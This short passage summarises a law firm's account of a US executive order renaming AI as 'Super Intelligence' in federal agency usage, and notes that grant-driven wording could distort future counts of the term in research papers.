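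Arnold & Porter explain in "What's In A Name?" (November 2026) that an executive order of 29 September told American federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI, without changing the legal definition. Bostrom's term now officially covers any AI system, however modest. During the AI winter, researchers dropped the name "artificial intelligence" because sponsors had come to dislike it. If researchers who want federal grants now start writing about "Super Intelligence", future counts of the term in papers will partly reflect who was applying for funding.
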